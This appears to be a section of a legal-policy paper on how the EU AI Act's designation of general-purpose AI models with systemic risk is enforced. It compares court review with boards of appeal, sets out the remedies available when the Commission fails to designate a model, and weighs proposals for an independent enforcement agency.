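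Zenner and Koomen (2026) add in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* that the Commission negotiates with foreign governments on trade and security. They report that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in 2025, after the United States threatened tariffs. EU law requires national data protection authorities to be independent, but Zenner and Koomen find no equivalent rule for the Commission as an enforcer.

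Political pressure could also lead to too much enforcement. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) warns that the Commission might penalise foreign companies to try to reduce Europe's dependence on their technology, and that a term as vague as "systemic risks" could serve political aims. As of March 2026, Bruegel had no evidence that the Commission had wrongly enforced the DMA, the Digital Services Act (DSA) or the AI Act, but it notes that bias through inaction is hard to detect.

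European law allows the same authority to investigate a case and decide it. In Menarini v Italy (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a competition authority could fine a company, because courts with full jurisdiction could review the fine. The EU courts have full jurisdiction over AI Act fines but not over designations, so the quality of the Commission's own procedure matters more for designations.

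### What a board of appeal can do

Several EU agencies have a board of appeal, a body of specialists that reviews the agency's decisions before a company can go to court. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has one for decisions such as rejecting a chemical's registration or demanding more safety tests. The board belongs to the agency but decides independently. Fasey and Bolzonello (2019) explain that it can exercise any power the agency has.

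| | ECHA's Board of Appeal | General Court |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Two lawyers and a technical expert | Judges, usually three |
| Scientific findings | Can examine them more closely than the courts | Looks for manifest errors |
| If there is a mistake | Can replace the decision or send it back | Can annul the decision |
| Effect of filing | Suspends the decision | Does not suspend the decision |
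| Next step | General Court | Court of Justice, on points of law |

The General Court confirmed the board's wider role in two cases, which ECHA's *For the first time, the General Court rules on decisions* summarises. Germany lost its argument that the board should not have examined the science behind a request for data on a rubber additive. In the other case, the chemicals company BASF Grenzach wanted the board to re-evaluate an antibacterial substance from the beginning. The court held that the board does not have to do that and mainly examines the company's arguments.

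A board can also decide quickly. In 2018 the developer of Aquind, a planned electricity cable between Britain and France, appealed to the board of the EU's energy agency. The board heard five experts invited by the company and decided two months after the appeal, according to the EU General Court's *Judgments nº T-735/18* (2020). The General Court annulled the decision because the board had looked only for manifest errors, as a court would, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2023. Such boards must now conduct a "full review", according to Oosterhuis (2023) in *The CJEU Judgment in C-46/21 P, Aquind v ACER*.

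If a designation were based on the flawed hacking test, in which a model gets ten attempts at each network and its rival only one, the General Court could only annul the designation. A board with ECHA's powers could question the testers and the provider's engineers, work out what a fair comparison would show, and either remove the designation or confirm it on better grounds.

ECHA's approach has weaknesses too. A 2018 review of the EU's chemicals law, quoted in an ECHA document, called the board "a vulnerable body" that depends heavily on its individual members, only one of whom may be a technical specialist. One specialist could hardly cover cyberattacks, biology and benchmark statistics. Automatic suspension would also be a problem if an AI model really was dangerous, although the energy agency's rules avoid this by letting its board decide whether to suspend.

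Providers of AI models have roughly the same protection as the chemicals industry has for comparable decisions. The act that most resembles a designation is the classification of a substance as hazardous. The Commission adopts these classifications, and ECHA's Board of Appeal does not review them, which is why the manufacturers of titanium dioxide challenged its classification directly in the General Court.

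### Is court review enough?

Defenders of the present system can point out that since 2022 the General Court has annulled the pigment's classification, Meta's designation for Marketplace and TikTok's supervisory fee. Zenner and Koomen argue that independent courts can also protect enforcement from aggressive litigants. As proof, they cite two rulings of September 2024, in which the Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google and an order that Apple repay €13 billion in State aid. A new agency would not replace the courts. Bruegel notes that the EU's securities and anti-money-laundering authorities, which it uses as models for an independent enforcer, are legally accountable only to the Court of Justice.

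Critics say that court review is too slow. Novelli and colleagues argue that the provider's right to contest a classification can expose errors in the Commission's method, but also lets companies "with deep pockets" delay the stricter rules. The concern about companies delaying the rules looks overstated. Neither a rebuttal nor a lawsuit suspends the Article 55 duties, so delay mostly hurts a provider whose challenge is valid. An expedited procedure would help, but only in a simple case.

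Critics also say that judges defer too much to the Commission's technical assessments. The titanium dioxide judgments are the strongest counterexample, but even there the courts found only that the experts had overlooked something. A provider that wins on that ground still doesn't know whether its model belongs in the systemic-risk class, which a board of appeal could decide.

Court review may also be too narrow. Novelli and colleagues argue that the AI Office's opaque role in preparing Commission decisions can hide the reasons for them and weaken any appeal. This criticism holds for delegated and implementing acts, which were their main subject, because nobody has a right to see the file behind a general rule. It is less convincing for a designation, because the provider can demand reasons and access to the evidence.

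Some legal uncertainty may be useful. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that legislators cannot remove all legal uncertainty about AI in advance, and that regulators and companies learn by negotiating what abstract requirements mean in practice. Fixing the rules too early would stop that learning. Court cases could contribute to that learning, for example by clarifying what "equivalent" capabilities are, but only slowly and only on the questions that a provider chose to raise.

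On balance, the courts adequately protect a designated provider against unfair procedure and poor reasoning. They are much less suited to resolving technical disputes quickly, and they offer almost nothing when the Commission fails to act.

### What people can do about a model that was not designated

Suppose a widely used model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, independent researchers find that it gives useful help with cyberattacks, and the Commission does not designate it. A hospital that fears such an attack cannot ask a court to order a designation, because the Act leaves that choice to the Commission. The table shows the other ways to put pressure on the Commission and what each can force it to do.

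| Tool | Who can use it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the AI Office | Anyone, about certain AI systems; companies that build on a model, about its provider | No investigation or designation |
| Qualified alert | The scientific panel | No designation |
| European Ombudsman | EU citizens, residents and companies | Answers and documents, but no new decision |
| Access to documents | EU citizens, residents and companies | A reasoned reply, which a court can review |
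| Parliamentary question | Members of the European Parliament | A reply |
| Action for annulment | Member states and the Parliament, without proving individual concern | Annulment, if there is a decision |

The AI Office opened its complaint tools in August 2026. The general tool covers AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to the European Commission. A separate channel lets companies that build on a model report its provider. The hospital could complain about a chatbot, but it could not complain that the underlying model had not undergone the Article 55 tests, because Article 55 does not apply to models outside the class. The whistleblower tool may be more useful, because an employee could reveal that the training had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would mean the model had been in the class all along.

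The scientific panel has the most influence, because it advises on the classification of models and can send alerts. An alert would make it harder for the Commission to defend inaction, since it would have a reasoned warning from its own experts on file. But the Commission could still decline to act, and the public has no right to demand an alert.

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration, meaning poor or unlawful conduct by the EU's administration. The Commission must answer the Ombudsman's questions and supply documents, but it can reject the Ombudsman's recommendations. The Ombudsman would be unlikely to second-guess a technical judgement about a model. A complaint about the missing list of systemic-risk models would be more likely to succeed, because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish one.

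Anyone living in the EU can also request Commission documents under Regulation 1049/2001. This is the only tool that gives an ordinary person or campaign group a decision they can challenge in the General Court, because a refusal is addressed to whoever made the request. The court would then decide only whether the Commission could keep the document secret, and would not assess whether the model is dangerous.

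The Commission may refuse access to documents if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. Novelli and colleagues consider the commercial exception too vague and want the Commission to read it narrowly for the AI Office. In EnBW (Case C-365/12 P, 2014), the Court of Justice let the Commission presume that releasing documents from a cartel file would harm commercial interests. The Commission would probably claim a similar presumption for its files on AI models.

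Members of the European Parliament can obtain facts more easily. After reports about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, the Polish member Piotr Müller asked how many officials worked on advanced models. The Commission's answer provided one of the staff figures below. The Parliament can also adopt resolutions, such as the one on DMA enforcement whose draft Agence Europe reported in April 2026, but these do not bind the Commission. The Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority, but that is far too drastic a response to one missing designation.

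If the Commission accepted a rebuttal on weak evidence, the Parliament or any member state could ask the court to annul the decision without passing the test that most private applicants fail. They would first have to learn of the decision, which the Commission does not have to publish. If the Commission had never considered a model, the court would have no decision to annul and no duty to enforce.

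The courts will therefore hear far more challenges to designations than to failures to designate. This suggests that, over the long term, case law will probably refine the protection of providers but leave the limits of the Commission's freedom not to act largely untested.

### How the prospect of lawsuits may affect the Commission

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports the answer to Müller, which put the AI safety unit at over 40 people and the whole Office at more than 140. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) cites a recommendation by the campaign group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The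 Office is also short of money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares its €46.5 million with the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute had at its start.

The AI Office also depends on what companies tell it, starting with their own estimates of training compute. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, campaign groups objected that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results (Uuk). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from a company blog (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

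The Commission has not announced any designation under the AI Act, so there is no direct evidence of how the risk of litigation affects it. The following points are inferences from its powers, its resources and the case law.

The Commission has good reason to rely on the compute presumption wherever it can. Designating a model below the threshold requires a technical assessment and gives the provider a decision to challenge. The few specialists who tested the model would then have to help defend the results in court for years. The Commission will probably designate few such models and start with the clearest cases. It may rely on criteria it can count, such as the number of business users, rather than on autonomy, but a designation based mainly on reach would also raise legal questions.

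The Commission may prefer to negotiate with a provider rather than designate its model. If the provider improves its testing after informal talks, the Commission gets much of what a designation would achieve, without the risk of losing in court. But outsiders cannot see what the provider promised, and no judge examines whether it was enough.

Litigation risk should improve the designations that the Commission does make. After the Marketplace and titanium dioxide judgments, its lawyers have good reason to insist on a hearing, current evidence and an answer to each serious objection. This benefits the public as well as the provider, because a careful decision is more likely to survive a court challenge. The benefit disappears if the preparation takes so long that the model is obsolete before it is designated.

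A provider can hardly challenge a designation in court when it is based on the provider's own figures. But if a provider reports too little compute and nobody notices, there is no designation and so no court case. More staff and independent checks would correct such underreporting, whereas giving providers better access to the courts would not.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest reform would be to add a right to a hearing to Article 52, like the one in the DSA. That would end the argument about whether Article 94 applies, and it would add little to the Commission's obligations, because the Charter requires a hearing anyway. The legislature had a chance to add one in 2026. MLex's *EU countries refine centralized governance in AI Act changes* reports that governments wanted to add due process guarantees to the Digital Omnibus while consolidating the AI Office's powers, but the final amendments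 left Article 52 unchanged. Until the law changes, the Commission could promise a hearing in its guidelines, as it has for rejected rebuttals.

A hearing would not give the provider an independent decision-maker. The Commission could go further by copying its own competition procedure, in which a hearing officer outside the investigating team settles disputes about deadlines and access to the file. This would help with disputes over confidential test results, though the officer could not decide whether the tests were sound.

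A board of appeal could, but it would be harder to create. EU boards of appeal review the decisions of agencies, whereas the Commission itself makes designations. A board inside the Commission that could overrule the commissioners would be new, and one that could only advise them would add little to the scientific panel. A board with binding powers would therefore probably require an agency. The board should have several technical members, a short deadline, and discretion to suspend the designation. *Advancing REACH* (Umweltbundesamt, 2021), the German environment agency's study of ECHA's board, also treats timelines, suspension and the scope of review as the main points for reform.

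Proposals for an agency differ in how much they would change. Novelli and colleagues suggest that the AI Office could become a separate agency with power to make binding decisions, which would partly free it from the Commission's political agenda. They also warn that the agency could become isolated, pursue its own aims or lack democratic legitimacy. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), from the think tank CERRE, proposes separating the Commission's legislative, enforcement and evaluation teams as a first step. Its more ambitious option is to split the Commission into three bodies, one of them an impartial regulator. Zenner and Koomen note that CERRE's members include companies such a regulator would supervise. The Greens/EFA group in the Parliament also wants an independent Digital Enforcement Agency.

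Zenner and Koomen propose three stages. Existing regulators would first form a forum. The EU would then turn HaDEA, an agency that manages health and digital funding programmes, into an enforcement agency for the largest platforms and general-purpose AI models, and later change the Treaties to make it fully independent. This plan avoids the cost of building a new body, but the second stage is legally difficult. HaDEA is an executive agency, and the 2003 regulation on such agencies bars them from tasks that involve political discretion and lets the Commission review the legality of their acts. Unless the legislature changed those rules for HaDEA, the Commission would still have the final say over its decisions.

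Any agency would also have to respect the Meroni doctrine, which prevents the EU from delegating wide discretion to agencies. The Court of Justice set out the doctrine in 1958 and relaxed it in 2014 for powers that the law defines precisely. Annex XIII is not precise, because it does not weight its criteria. The legislature might therefore have to specify when a model qualifies as posing systemic risk, which would make designations more predictable but easier for developers to avoid.

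Political resistance is another obstacle. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* that Brussels and national capitals are reluctant to give up powers and that governments do not want to pay for a costly new body.

Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the DSA but not, at present, for the AI Act, because it doubts that an agency would be both effective and feasible. This seems the better view for now, since the Commission has only just begun to enforce the rules on AI models, and moving a few dozen specialists to a new institution could interrupt the work for years. The disruption would also be worthwhile only if the agency were truly independent. Bruegel cites research on competition authorities which found that independence improved enforcement, but not when governments kept some control in practice.

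None of these reforms would help the hospital in the example much. An independent agency might be less afraid of foreign retaliation, but outsiders would still need standing to challenge its inaction. EU environmental law has a more direct solution. Under the Aarhus Regulation, qualifying environmental organisations can ask an EU institution to review its own administrative act or failure to act, and can challenge the reply in the General Court. A similar right for AI safety and consumer groups would oblige the Commission to explain why it had not designated a particular model. For this to work, the legislature would also have to require the Commission to publish its decisions accepting rebuttals, with business secrets removed. It would also have to limit who can apply, so that requests did not overwhelm a small office.
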